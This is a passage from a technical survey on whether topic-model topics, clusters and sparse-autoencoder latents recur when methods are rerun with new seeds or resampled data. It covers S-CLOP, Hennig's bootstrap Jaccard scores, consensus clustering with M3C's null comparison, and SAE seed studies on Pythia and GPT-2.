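Mantyla and colleagues clustered the topics from their Firefox runs into 20 groups, which include a clear example of each. The scores below give the average similarity between the topics in a group, based on each topic's ten leading words.

| | Most stable group | Least stable group |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.948 | 0.335 |
| Jaccard index | 0.813 | 0.289 |
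| Leading words of one topic | backed, changeset, tree, closed, backout | update, add, version, support, changes |
| Leading words of another topic | backed, changeset, tree, closed, backout | style, css, text, servo, https |

The stable topic is about commits that undo an earlier change. All 20 topics in the group begin with the same five words in the same order and differ only in places six to ten. Programmers probably write these messages to a formula, so the words almost always occur together and every run groups them.

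Mantyla and colleagues say the unstable group is about updates, additions, fixes and changes. Such words are common in any collection of commit messages and can appear next to almost anything, so they don't tie a topic to particular documents. But the two sample topics in the last column share no leading words, and the second seems to be about styling web pages. The clustering had to put every topic in a group, so this group may be a set of leftovers more than a single topic that varies. Either way, a researcher with only one run would see ten plausible words and could not tell from them that the topic would not recur.

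The group in the middle of the ranking, about build files, had a Jaccard index of 0.462, which corresponds to ten-word lists that share six or seven words. Most of us would probably give two such lists the same name.

### S-CLOP, a score for a set of runs

Rieger and colleagues developed S-CLOP, a single number for how well several runs agree. They fitted LDA with 50 topics to 7,657 articles that *USA Today* published between June and November 2016. S-CLOP first compares topics on more than the usual ten words. A word counts as part of a topic if it makes up more than one in 500 of the topic's word assignments, which leaves about 100 words per topic. The similarity of two topics is the Jaccard index of their word lists.

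The next step joins the topics from all R runs into a tree, with the most similar topics joined first. An algorithm then cuts the tree into groups. Ideally each group would contain exactly one topic from each run, and every departure from this has a cost:

U(g) = (1/R) × Σ_r |t_r − 1| × Σ_r t_r

Here t_r is the number of topics in group g that come from run r. With four runs, the costs are as follows.

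| Group contains | Cost |
|---|---|
| one topic from each of the four runs | 0 |
| one topic from each of three runs | 0.75 |
| one topic from each of two runs | 1 |
| a single topic | 0.75 |
| two topics from each of the four runs | 8 |

The algorithm chooses the cuts that give the lowest total penalty. S-CLOP is one minus the ratio of that total to the highest possible total, which occurs when every topic is in its own cluster.

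Rieger and colleagues show this on four runs, three chosen as representative and one as unusually different from the rest. The 200 topics formed 61 groups with a total penalty of 25. The worst case is 200 × 0.75 = 150, so S-CLOP is 1 − 25/150 = 0.83. Topics on the Trump and Clinton campaigns and on Olympic medals recurred reliably. The fourth run had several topics without any close counterpart, including those they labelled "Terrorism", "Video Games" and "Gender Debate". An article on the newspaper's 2016 coverage based only on this run could have listed terrorism as one of its 50 themes and plotted its rise and fall, whereas any of the other three runs would probably have produced no such topic.

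For two runs, S-CLOP is the share of topics that the tree joins directly to a topic from the other run. In 100 batches of 100 runs, the average S-CLOP between a run and the others in its batch was between 0.796 and 0.877. So around one topic in six had no partner in a second run on the same texts with the same settings.

S-CLOP may even overstate how well topics recur, because the algorithm looks only at how many topics each run contributes to a group. It sets no minimum similarity, so two leftover topics can count as a match if the tree happens to join them. If the tree joined topics at random, about two thirds of them would end up in a pair and half of those pairs would be across runs, which gives an S-CLOP of about 0.34. The scores on the *USA Today* articles are far above that, but a score of 0.5 would be much weaker evidence of recurrence than it looks.

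### What a changed topic does to a study

In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 50 studies from outside computer science that had applied a topic model to text. In 94% of them, the purpose was to discover categories for people to read, and 68% of those named the topics. In 64% of the studies, the researchers also used the topic proportions to classify individual texts. Hoyle and colleagues compare this use of topic models with traditional content analysis, in which people read the texts and agree on a set of codes. If a human coder read the same texts twice and came up with different codes, we would doubt both sets.

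When topics change between runs, a study that names them may end up with a different list of themes. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), an analysis of what education communities on Reddit write about generative AI, is unusual in reporting how much its topics changed. The study repeated its topic model with several seeds and found an average Jaccard index of about 0.34 between matched topics, equivalent to ten-word lists that share five words. Overall coherence (how well a topic's leading words go together) varied much less, and its ranking of 15, 18 and 20 topics did not change with the seed, so the coherence scores alone would have made the results look stable. The paper therefore cautions that its 17 theme labels describe the run with seed 42.

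A study that counts topics depends on which documents belong to each topic, and that seems to vary between runs more than the topics' words do. Hoyle and colleagues fitted LDA ten times in each of 16 settings with MALLET, a program that uses Gibbs sampling, and changed the hyperparameters (the settings a user has to choose in advance) every time. They measured the distance between matched topics by rank-biased overlap, with 0 for identical rankings. The distance was 0.22 to 0.41 for word rankings and 0.62 to 0.80 for document rankings. The two aren't strictly comparable, since thousands of documents can have nearly the same share of a topic and easily swap places. But anyone who uses the top-ranked documents as examples of a topic will probably find many different ones in the next run, even if the topic would still be given the same name.

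Some uses of topic models don't depend on individual topics. For instance, one can treat the topic proportions as coordinates and ask only which documents are similar. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) compared LDA models that differed only in their seed. It compared the whole structure of relations each model produced, after rotating the structures to fit each other as well as possible. The seed made more difference with 5 topics than with 200. But Hoyle and colleagues found that matched word lists from LDA mostly agreed less as the number of topics grew. Both can be true, because many small topics can be reshuffled between runs while similar documents stay close together.

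### Topics that repeat without being the true ones

So far, agreement between runs has been the measure of success. For real texts there is little else to go by, since nobody knows which topics generated them. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, instead generated texts by the process LDA assumes, so the true topics were known. They fixed 10 topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and generated 50 corpora from them, each with 1,000 documents of 100 to 300 words. Then they fitted LDA to every corpus 50 times, with a different seed and a new shuffle of the texts each time.

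They did all this for five kinds of topic. In the easiest, each topic has 100 equally probable words that appear in no other topic. In two more, the probabilities follow a bell curve over neighbouring words, which is narrow in one and wide enough in the other for adjacent topics to overlap. The last two draw the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, as LDA assumes.

Their *Instability* measure takes a set of similarity scores m for each corpus and computes how far its mean and variance are from the ideal, a mean of 1 and a variance of 0:

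Instability = √((mean(m) − 1)² + var(m)²), averaged over the corpora

Magsarjav and colleagues distinguish repeatability from recovery by applying the same formula to two sets of scores. One set compares the first run on a corpus with the other 49, and the other compares all 50 runs with the true topics. In an invented example, the other runs have an average similarity of 0.95 to the first, and all the runs have an average similarity of 0.70 to the true topics, with a variance of 0.002 in both cases. Instability is then 0.05 between runs and 0.30 against the true topics, so the runs agree closely with one another but much less with the truth. The variance has little effect here, and it is usually small for such scores, so Instability is in practice close to one minus the average similarity.

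Magsarjav and colleagues found this pattern in most of their conditions. They first compared the topics' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions. By this measure, runs resembled each other much more than they resembled the truth for all five kinds of topic. Comparing the ten leading words gave the same result for both Dirichlet kinds and the wide bell curve, but the gap was smaller or absent for the narrow one. LDA matched the true leading words as well as it matched its own earlier output only for the topics without shared words. That exception is hard to interpret, because all 100 words of such a topic are equally probable and the paper does not explain which ten were counted as the true leading words.

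Fifty runs can agree on the wrong topics partly because they are all fitted to the same sample. In the easiest condition, each topic produces about 20,000 words per corpus, so a word with a true probability of 1% should occur about 200 times, give or take 14. If it happens to occur 214 times, every run on that corpus will give it a probability slightly above 1%. This shared error is harmless for most purposes, and it explains some of the gap for whole distributions.

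Another part of the gap comes from how Magsarjav and colleagues built the true topics. With the smaller Dirichlet setting, a topic puts nearly all its probability on one or two words. The rest of its true top ten would hardly ever occur in texts of this length, and the simulation inserts each missing word a few times so that the whole vocabulary appears. No method could learn the order of those words from the texts. The study is convincing on its main claim, that agreement between runs does not establish that the topics are correct, but it doesn't show how often LDA returns a topic that would seriously mislead a reader. The test is easy in one respect, since LDA generated the texts and each document is almost entirely about one topic. Real texts don't follow LDA's assumptions, so all runs can also share the errors those assumptions cause.

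Magsarjav and colleagues compared runs only within each corpus, although they had 50 corpora from the same source. Comparing runs across corpora would have been informative, because chance features of each sample would differ between runs and lower their agreement, while errors caused by the model's assumptions would remain.

### Do newer methods vary less?

*Neural topic models* still represent topics as word distributions but estimate them with a neural network. Hoyle and colleagues compared four of them with LDA in MALLET, on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. LDA had the most stable word rankings in all 16 settings. The distances between its runs were 0.22 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 to 0.84 for the neural models. When they fixed the hyperparameters at good defaults and varied only the seed, the neural models improved, but LDA remained more stable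 in most settings. They also reviewed 35 papers proposing neural topic models, none of which had compared models on stability.

One example is a topic about tropical storms. In LDA, the most distant of nine further runs shared nine of its ten leading words with the first run. In one of the neural models, the topic's leading words in the first run began with *tropical*, *mph*, *storm* and *hurricane*, while those in the most distant run included *dvorak* (a technique for estimating a storm's strength), *southwestward* and *intensifying*. A reader could still label both lists "storms", so the concept recurred, but the component did not recur by any of the usual matching rules.

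BERTopic, a popular method based on embeddings, uses a pretrained language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. A program called UMAP compresses these lists, and another called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups, each of which becomes a topic. Documents that fit nowhere go into a leftover group. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) attributes the variation between runs to UMAP and HDBSCAN, and warns that the same parameters may give different topics on a rerun. UMAP is the more likely source, since HDBSCAN makes no random choices of its own.

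Two papers measure agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index. *TriTopic* (2026) reports about 0.72 for standard methods that cluster embeddings. The figure supports the paper's case for its own alternative, which is a reason to emphasise instability. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of the personal harms of QAnon radicalisation, compared three methods on 12,747 posts before choosing one. With 50 topics and three runs each, BERTopic scored 0.873, a method in which a language model proposes the topics scored 0.533, and LDA scored 0.135.

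LDA was thus the most stable method in one comparison and by far the least stable in another, partly because the measures differed. Hoyle and colleagues' strongest result for LDA concerns words, whereas the adjusted Rand index concerns documents, on which LDA was also weaker in their tests. The index also requires each post to have a single topic, so when two LDA topics have almost equal shares of a post, a small change can move it from one to the other. The program that fits LDA can matter too. Hoyle and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that a common alternative to Gibbs sampling produces worse topics. The QAnon result comes from three runs on one set of posts. I think it is decent evidence that BERTopic assigns documents more consistently than LDA, but weak evidence about how stable LDA's topics are.

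High agreement between BERTopic runs may also come from the pretrained model that produces the embeddings. It is the same in every run, so every run starts from the same similarities between documents. Any quirk in those similarities, such as grouping posts by tone rather than subject, will recur each time. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, a neural model that also uses pretrained embeddings sometimes matched LDA on document rankings, and they suggest the embeddings as a possible reason. Changing the embedding model between runs would be a harder test than changing the seed.

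Language models that write topics directly usually return a name for each topic rather than a list of words, so overlap measures for word lists don't apply. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) makes the same point about coherence. Two runs can return the same name for different documents, or different names for the same ones, so the comparison has to use the documents. The QAnon study did this, but its language-model topics had a diversity score of only 0.092, against 0.700 for BERTopic. If many of the 50 topics were near-duplicates, a post could easily move from one to another between runs without any real change in what the method had found.

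## Clusterings on resampled data: bootstrap and consensus checks

The topic-model reruns above mostly kept the texts fixed and changed the seed. People who cluster patients or customers usually want to know instead whether another sample would have fallen into the same groups. They rarely have another sample, so they resample the data they have and cluster each resample.

Von Luxburg lists several ways to make substitute datasets, including taking random subsamples, adding noise to the points and drawing new points from a fitted model. Each requires choosing how much to change the data. If the change is too small, every run returns the same groups and their agreement means nothing, but too large a change destroys the structure the clustering was supposed to find. She considers this trade-off hard to quantify in practice.

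### Scoring each cluster separately

Hennig (2007), in *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability*, points out that one clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters. His procedure therefore scores every cluster:

1. Cluster the original data, which contain n items.
2. Draw n items from the data at random with replacement. This is a *bootstrap sample*. Some items come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
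3. Cluster the bootstrap sample with the same method and settings.
4. For each original cluster, take those of its items that are in the bootstrap sample, compute their Jaccard index with every new cluster, and record the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 100 times, and average the recorded values for each cluster.

Suppose an original cluster has 40 items and 25 of them are in the bootstrap sample. One new cluster contains 20 of the 25 and 5 other items, so the Jaccard index is 20/30, or 0.67. Another contains the remaining 5 and 30 other items, so its index is 5/55, or 0.09. The procedure records the larger value, 0.67, for this run.

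Hennig also wrote R software for this. Its manual page, R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, gives guidelines for interpreting the averages.

| Mean Jaccard index | Guideline |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | may indicate a pattern, but which items belong to it is highly doubtful |
| below 0.6 | should not be trusted |

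The software also counts how often a cluster *dissolves* (a best match of 0.5 or less) and how often it *recovers* (a best match above 0.75). These counts can distinguish clusters that have the same average. A cluster that scores 0.75 in all 100 runs never dissolves or recovers. A cluster that scores 1 in half the runs and 0.5 in the other half has the same average, but it recovers 50 times and dissolves 50 times. The first cluster probably has a vague edge, while the second may merge with a neighbour of equal size in half the runs.

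A Jaccard index above the 0.5 cut-off means that more than half of the new cluster's items come from the original cluster, so no other original cluster can match it equally well. The other cut-offs are conventions, and they are much easier to meet for large clusters. If a clustering puts 90% of the items in one cluster, and each rerun also makes a cluster of 90% but fills it at random, the two clusters would share 81% of all items and together cover 99%, for an index of 0.82. A cluster with 10% of the items would score about 0.10 under the same conditions, and its best match would be the large new cluster. Merging also favors large clusters. If a cluster of 90 items absorbs a cluster of 10, the larger one still scores 0.9 and the smaller one scores 0.1.

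The R software offers other kinds of resampling. One replaces about 5% of the points at random with scattered noise, to test whether a few stray points can break up a cluster. According to the manual page, Hennig's 2007 results showed that the bootstrap was generally informative and often gave much the same results as subsampling, while replacing points with noise sometimes gave different information. Adding a little noise to every point did not work well. By default, the software runs only the bootstrap.

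### Counting how often two items end up together

*Consensus clustering* follows pairs of items instead of clusters. Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, introduced it for data on gene activity. In such studies the items are typically tissue samples from patients, and researchers hope that the clusters are subtypes of a disease. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, describe the calculation. The user fixes the number of clusters K, draws many random subsamples (80% of the items each, for example) and clusters each one. The *consensus index* of items i and j is then

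M(i, j) = subsamples that put i and j in the same cluster / subsamples that contain both i and j

Here are six subsamples and one pair of items:

| Subsample | Contains i | Contains j | Same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | – |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | no | yes | – |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes |

Both items appear in four of the six subsamples and share a cluster in three of those four, so their consensus index is 3/4, or 0.75. Dividing by all six would give 0.5, because it would count a missing item as a disagreement. If each subsample contains 80% of the items, a given pair appears together in about 64 of every 100 subsamples.

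The indices of all pairs form the *consensus matrix*. The same counting works for reruns that differ only in their starting centres, so the 4-by-2 rectangle from the first section can serve as an example. Plain random starts lead to the left–right grouping two thirds of the time and to the bottom–top grouping one third of the time:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
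| **B** | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| **C** | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| **D** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

If every run had returned the left–right grouping, the matrix would contain only ones and zeros, with a block of ones for A and B and another for C and D. Researchers usually draw the matrix as a heatmap and place items that are often grouped together next to each other. Stable clusters then appear as solid squares along the diagonal, and an item that switches between two clusters appears as a pale stripe across both squares.

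A common summary is the *proportion of ambiguous clustering* (PAC), the share of pairs whose index is neither close to 0 nor close to 1, so a perfectly stable clustering has a PAC of 0. John and colleagues set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9. In the rectangle, four of the six pairs fall between these limits, so PAC is 0.67.

Both procedures measure whether a clustering method groups the same items in the same way each time, but not whether there is any gap between the groups.

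### One elongated cloud, split the same way every time

The theory of clustering stability defines the *instability* of a method as the expected distance between its clusterings of two fresh samples of n points. The distance is the share of points that the two clusterings label differently, after renumbering the clusters to agree as well as possible. If the samples share too few points, one must first extend each clustering to the other's points. For k-means, each new point gets the label of its nearest centre.

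Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved the central theorem in 2006, and von Luxburg restates it in her overview. It applies to the idealised k-means from the first section, which always finds the global minimum of its objective. As the samples grow, instability falls to zero if the population they are drawn from has a single best set of K centres, but not if several sets are equally good.

If the population has a single best set of centres, the centres that k-means finds in any large enough sample lie very close to it. The centres from two such samples therefore lie close to each other, as do the boundaries between their clusters, so few points change clusters. If there are instead three equally good solutions, as when three identical clusters form a symmetrical triangle and K is 2, each sample ends up near one of the three by chance. Two samples lead to different solutions with probability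 2/3, and when they do, the clusterings differ by some fixed amount however large the samples are.

The theorem does not require the data to contain clusters. Take a single cloud of normally distributed points in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 2 along its length and 1 across its width. Its density falls steadily from the centre, so it has no groups to find, but k-means with K = 2 must still cut it in two. Before the cut, the average squared distance from the points to their centre is 4 + 1 = 5. A straight cut through the centre reduces this by 2/π (about 0.64) of the variance perpendicular to the cut.

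| Cloud | Average cost after cutting its length in half | Average cost after cutting its width in half |
|---|---|---|
| Elongated (standard deviations 2 and 1) | 5 − 0.64 × 4 = 2.45 | 5 − 0.64 × 1 = 4.36 |
| Round (standard deviations 1 and 1) | 2 − 0.64 × 1 = 1.36 | 2 − 0.64 × 1 = 1.36 |

The elongated cloud has one best cut, so the idealised k-means makes almost the same cut in every large sample. The round cloud can be cut equally well in any direction, so random variation in each sample determines the direction. If the directions in two samples are independent, the angle between the cuts can be anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees, and on average a quarter of the points change sides. A large-sample approximation gives the corresponding figures for the elongated cloud.

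| Points in each sample | Elongated cloud: points that change sides | Round cloud: points that change sides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8% | about 25% |
| 1,000 | about 2.4% | about 25% |
| 10,000 | about 0.8% | about 25% |

At 1,000 points, a change of 2.4% corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.95 for each half of the elongated cloud. Both halves are highly stable clusters by the R manual's guidelines, and they would look even more stable with more data. The manual also warns that inflexible clustering methods can give clusters that are stable but not valid, and k-means with two centres is among the most inflexible methods.

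Even the round cloud's halves have an average Jaccard index of 0.62 across independent samples, just inside the range that "may indicate a pattern". Bootstrap samples would probably score higher, because any one sample from a round cloud is slightly longer in one direction by chance, and bootstrap samples drawn from it tend to be longer in the same direction. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that researchers can draw as many fresh samples as they like.

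Von Luxburg calls the theorem's interpretation "distressing". Real data are rarely perfectly symmetrical, so nearly any K has one best solution, which will look stable in a large enough sample whether or not K is sensible. Later work by Shamir and Tishby, which she summarises, is more encouraging because it looks at how quickly instability falls as the sample grows. Small differences between samples shift the boundary between two clusters slightly, so some points near it change sides. Many do if the boundary runs through a dense region, and almost none do if it runs through a gap. Two separate clusters should therefore be more stable than two halves of one cloud at the same sample size. The level of stability is not very informative by itself, but it can be when compared with the level that a cloud without gaps would reach.

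### When k-means starts at random

Ordinary k-means can also stop at a local optimum, as it did in the rectangle. Von Luxburg distinguishes between *jittering*, in which the boundaries of one solution shift slightly from sample to sample, and *jumping*, in which the method ends at a different solution. The idealised k-means can jump only when there are ties, but ordinary k-means can jump whenever its starting point changes. She expects jumping to have the larger effect on stability scores, since two different solutions usually disagree on many more points than two slightly shifted versions of one solution.

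Jumping can be a useful sign that K is too large. If clusters are well separated, a centre that starts inside one of them tends to stay there. Suppose the data consist of two such clusters on a line. With K = 2 and one starting centre in each, every run finds the two clusters. With K = 3, one cluster gets two centres and is split. Which cluster is split depends on the start, and each outcome has a probability close to one half. The result is unstable because one of the three components is spurious. Mathematicians have proved this only for two well-separated normal clusters in one dimension, but von Luxburg conjectures that it holds more widely.

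There is no such rule when K is too small. Von Luxburg describes three round clusters, two side by side at the top and the third below the left one. The top two are 10 units apart and the left two are 14 apart. With K = 2, one pair must merge. If two clusters a distance d apart contain shares v and w of the points, merging them adds vw/(v + w) × d² to the average squared distance between a point and its cluster center.

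| Shares of the points | Cost of merging the top pair | Cost of merging the left pair | Ordinary k-means over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 16.7 | 32.7 | nearly always merges the top pair |
| 60% in the top right cluster, 20% in each of the others | 15.0 | 19.6 | sometimes merges the top pair, sometimes the left pair |

Merging the top pair is the best solution in both cases, so the idealised k-means would be stable in both. Ordinary k-means is unstable in the second, although both cases have three real clusters and the same K, which is too small. Whether a result with too few clusters is stable may therefore depend on something as incidental as the clusters' relative sizes.

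Varying the random start doesn't reveal that the elongated cloud is a single cluster either. Suppose k-means starts with a cut 80 degrees away from the best one, almost along the cloud's length. When the centres move to the means of the two halves, they move much further along the length than across it, because the points are more spread out in that direction. This brings the next cut closer to the best one. For this cloud, each round divides the tangent of the error by four, so the error shrinks from 80 degrees to about 55, 20, 5 and then 1, and nearly every start leads to the same cut. Von Luxburg considers the theorem's negative result an artefact of the idealised k-means, which is right when extra centres could end up in any of several clusters. For a single elongated cloud with K = 2, the negative result also holds for ordinary k-means.

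### Clean groups in data without any

Consensus clustering has the same weakness. John and colleagues recount earlier simulations in which it found structure in data with only one group. One of these used about 300 points spread evenly over a disc, each with values for 1,000 simulated genes. Consensus clustering with k-means, run on 250 subsamples of 80%, produced clean blocks for two, three and four clusters. Because a disc is round, new samples from it should split in different directions. But all 250 subsamples came from the same 300 points, so a few points that happened to stick out at the edge may have fixed the direction of the cuts.

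Real gene data are less round, because many genes rise and fall together. The same simulations also imitated a real study of 202 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, in which researchers had reported four subtypes. The simulated patients had the same correlations between genes as the real ones but were drawn from a single normal distribution. The consensus matrix for four clusters looked as crisp for one typical simulated dataset as for the real patients. The crisp matrix therefore gives no support to the four subtypes, because it would have looked much the same without any, but this doesn't prove that the subtypes are wrong.

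A popular way to confirm clusters in a second group of patients also failed. It picks the genes that best distinguish the clusters in the first dataset, then sorts the second group by those genes. In the simulations, 551 genes picked this way from a dataset with no clusters produced the expected pattern of four gene blocks and four patient groups in all nine other datasets, which also had no clusters. The chosen genes were strongly correlated with each other in every dataset, so sorting the patients by them was bound to produce blocks. A component can thus recur in new data because both datasets share a correlation between variables, even though neither contains separate groups.

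*Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* used consensus clustering to divide 80 samples into two classes, of 44 and 36, which it describes as stable and biologically meaningful. The classes were not significantly associated with subspecies, sex, age class or health as reported by the animals' managers. They could reflect an unrecorded biological difference, but a single elongated cloud of data points would also split into two stable classes of roughly this size, so their stability does little to distinguish these explanations.

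### Comparing with data that have no clusters

M3C, the method of John and colleagues, tests whether the real data cluster more stably than comparable data without clusters. This provides a chance baseline like those described earlier for latents, built to match one particular dataset. The most important choice is how to generate the comparison data.

Von Luxburg mentions two common ways to generate the comparison data: drawing points evenly over the range of the data, and scrambling each variable separately across the items. Both can fail on an elongated cloud. For example, two genes with equal variance and a correlation of 0.6 form a cloud along the diagonal that is twice as long as it is wide, as in the example above. Scrambling each gene separately removes the correlation and leaves a round cloud. The real data would then look much more stable than the comparison data and seem to contain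 two clusters, even though the datasets differ only in correlation.

M3C preserves the shape. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most and the spread along each of them. It then gives every simulated patient a random position, drawn from a normal distribution with the same spread in each direction, and converts these positions back into gene values. The result is a single smooth cloud as elongated as the real data, without any gaps. M3C makes 100 such datasets, runs the whole consensus clustering on each of them and records PAC for every K. The p-value for a given K is

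p = (number of simulated datasets with a PAC as low as the real one or lower + 1) / (100 + 1)

If three of the simulated datasets are at least as stable as the real data, p is 4/101, or 0.04. This formula can't give a value below 1/101, so M3C also fits a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to the simulated scores to estimate smaller p-values. Each K needs its own comparison because PAC depends on K even when the data have no clusters. In John and colleagues' simulated data with one group, PAC fell steadily as K increased from 2 to 10, so the clustering seemed increasingly stable. After the correction, none of the p-values was significant.

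John and colleagues reanalysed seven published datasets, mostly from cancer research, whose original studies had reported subtypes. They found no significant evidence of clusters in two of them, a lupus dataset and a breast cancer dataset, each with seven reported subtypes. The lowest p-value for any K was 0.15 for lupus and 0.27 for breast cancer. John and colleagues suggest that the lupus subtypes are better described as a noisy spectrum than as distinct states. The other five datasets showed significant evidence of clusters. In the glioblastoma data, for example, four clusters were more stable than would be expected if the data formed a single cloud (p = 0.00059), although the heatmap alone could not show this.

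A high p-value doesn't prove that there are no clusters, because a small study may miss weak ones. Low p-values need more care than John and colleagues suggest. They treat rejection of a single normal distribution as evidence for clusters, but a single group can also be non-normal if it is skewed or curved. They also compute a p-value for each K from 2 to 10. If these nine tests were independent, data without clusters would have a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The tests share the same data, so the real chance is lower, but it is still above 5%. Multiplying the lowest p-value by nine is a strict correction for this. The glioblastoma result stays well below 0.05 after the correction, while the ovarian cancer result would rise from 0.0078 to 0.07.

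Von Luxburg wrote in 2010 that, in her experience, correcting stability scores against comparison data often had no effect, though she had not studied this thoroughly. John and colleagues' results suggest that the correction can change the conclusion, at least for gene data, where the variables are strongly correlated. They also note that a good p-value for some K does not guarantee that the same clusters, or even the same number of them, will appear in an independent dataset. This limit applies to every method in this section.

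The correction takes a lot of computation. With 100 simulated datasets and 100 subsamples of each, M3C runs the clustering 10,000 times for every K, on top of the runs on the real data. For five of the gene datasets, with only 25 simulations each, this took between 2 and 25 minutes on one processor thread. John and colleagues found that the running time was roughly proportional to N^2.4, where N is the number of samples, so ten times as many samples take about 250 times as long. Studies that measure gene activity in single cells can include tens of thousands of cells. *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* describes ordinary consensus clustering as computationally prohibitive at that scale, even without simulated comparison data, and proposes clustering tiny random subsets of cells and genes instead, which makes each run much faster. A cluster of cells found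 this way still needs a comparison with cluster-free data before its stability can count as evidence that the cells form a separate type.

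## Sparse autoencoders trained again with another seed or more data

Bootstrap checks on clusterings apply the same method to resampled data. Most SAE reruns keep both the method and the data and change only the starting weights, but a large part of the dictionary still changes.

### From two SAEs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Under their strict encoder-and-decoder rule, only 42% of the latents in the first SAE had a counterpart in the second. The 30% mentioned earlier for Llama 3 8B came from SAEs with about 131,000 latents.

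They then trained seven more SAEs from other seeds. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only 0.58^8, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. The dictionary must therefore contain both latents that recur often and latents that rarely do.

Paulo and Belrose also tracked how the share of latents found in only one SAE fell as they added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero, and they conclude that some latents would never have a match in another run. Nine runs are too few to tell where the curve levels off, and the 35% probably includes some latents that occasionally recur.

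The overlap between seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the width or k, and rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers of the network and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

Later work only partly confirms the effects of width and k. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of latents that almost never recur, using three widths from 16,384 to 65,536. As width grew, this share rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. Song and colleagues tried six values of k from 20 to 640. The runs agreed best at k = 20 on Pythia-160M, as expected if a small k helps, but at k = 80 on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

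### Rare latents recur less often

Latents that are active on more tokens tend to recur more. Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often the latents were active.

| Activations per million tokens | Latent pairs | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
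| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

The amount of training data per latent probably explains part of this. In a TopK SAE, the reconstruction loss adjusts a latent's vectors only on tokens where the latent is active. In a run of 500 million tokens, a latent active on 10 tokens per million is trained on 5,000 tokens, while one active on 10,000 per million is trained on 5 million.

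Part of the trend may come from how Song and colleagues measured frequency. They assigned each matched pair the lower of its two latents' frequencies. A common latent with no real counterpart gets paired with a leftover latent, which may well be rare, and the bad pair is then counted in a low-frequency group. Paulo and Belrose used the frequency in one SAE only and found a less regular pattern. The most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and the rarest in none, but many unmatched latents were active more often than the average latent that recurred in every run. Frequency is therefore a poor substitute for a rerun when checking whether a particular latent recurs.

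### Good descriptions of latents that do not recur

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched latents were noise. A language model described each latent from 40 examples, then used the description to predict which of 200 new passages activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the latents scored above 0.8.

Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many latents found in only one run also had high-scoring ones. One in the first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it, and the partner's vague description, about single characters inside longer words, scored 0.56. Another latent responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal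 text, and its description scored 0.91. Its partner responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

Paulo and Belrose chose these examples for their high score in the first SAE and low score in the second, so the examples don't show how common such cases are. One-to-one matching also assigns every latent a partner, even a poor one. The second SAE might still respond to Supreme Court citations through several latents together, which this kind of matching cannot detect. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run probably misses a number of interpretable features. If a single SAE has no latent for a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

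### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

With 95 comparisons per latent, Gerasimov and colleagues could estimate each latent's recurrence rate much more precisely. Each of their SAEs had 16,384 latents and k = 64, and was trained on layer 7 GPT-2 activations from a billion tokens. The average recurrence rate was about 0.75. By their definitions, 52% of the latents were stable (a rate of at least 95%) and 10% were unstable (at most 5%). The rest fell in between, mostly towards the upper end.

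The average recurrence rate is also the expected share of latents that a single further run would find again, so it can be compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The gap is large, but the experiments differed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, used a different network, and trained SAEs half as wide on the activations passed from one layer to the next (the *residual stream*) instead of the output of a feed-forward block. Requiring the encoder vectors to match as well can only lower the share, but nobody has measured how much of the gap this requirement explains.

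The exact shares are also less certain than they look. In a second comparison, across networks and layers, Gerasimov and colleagues report different shares for what appears to be the same GPT-2 configuration, with 45% of latents stable and 8% unstable. Small differences between settings in these results are therefore weak evidence.

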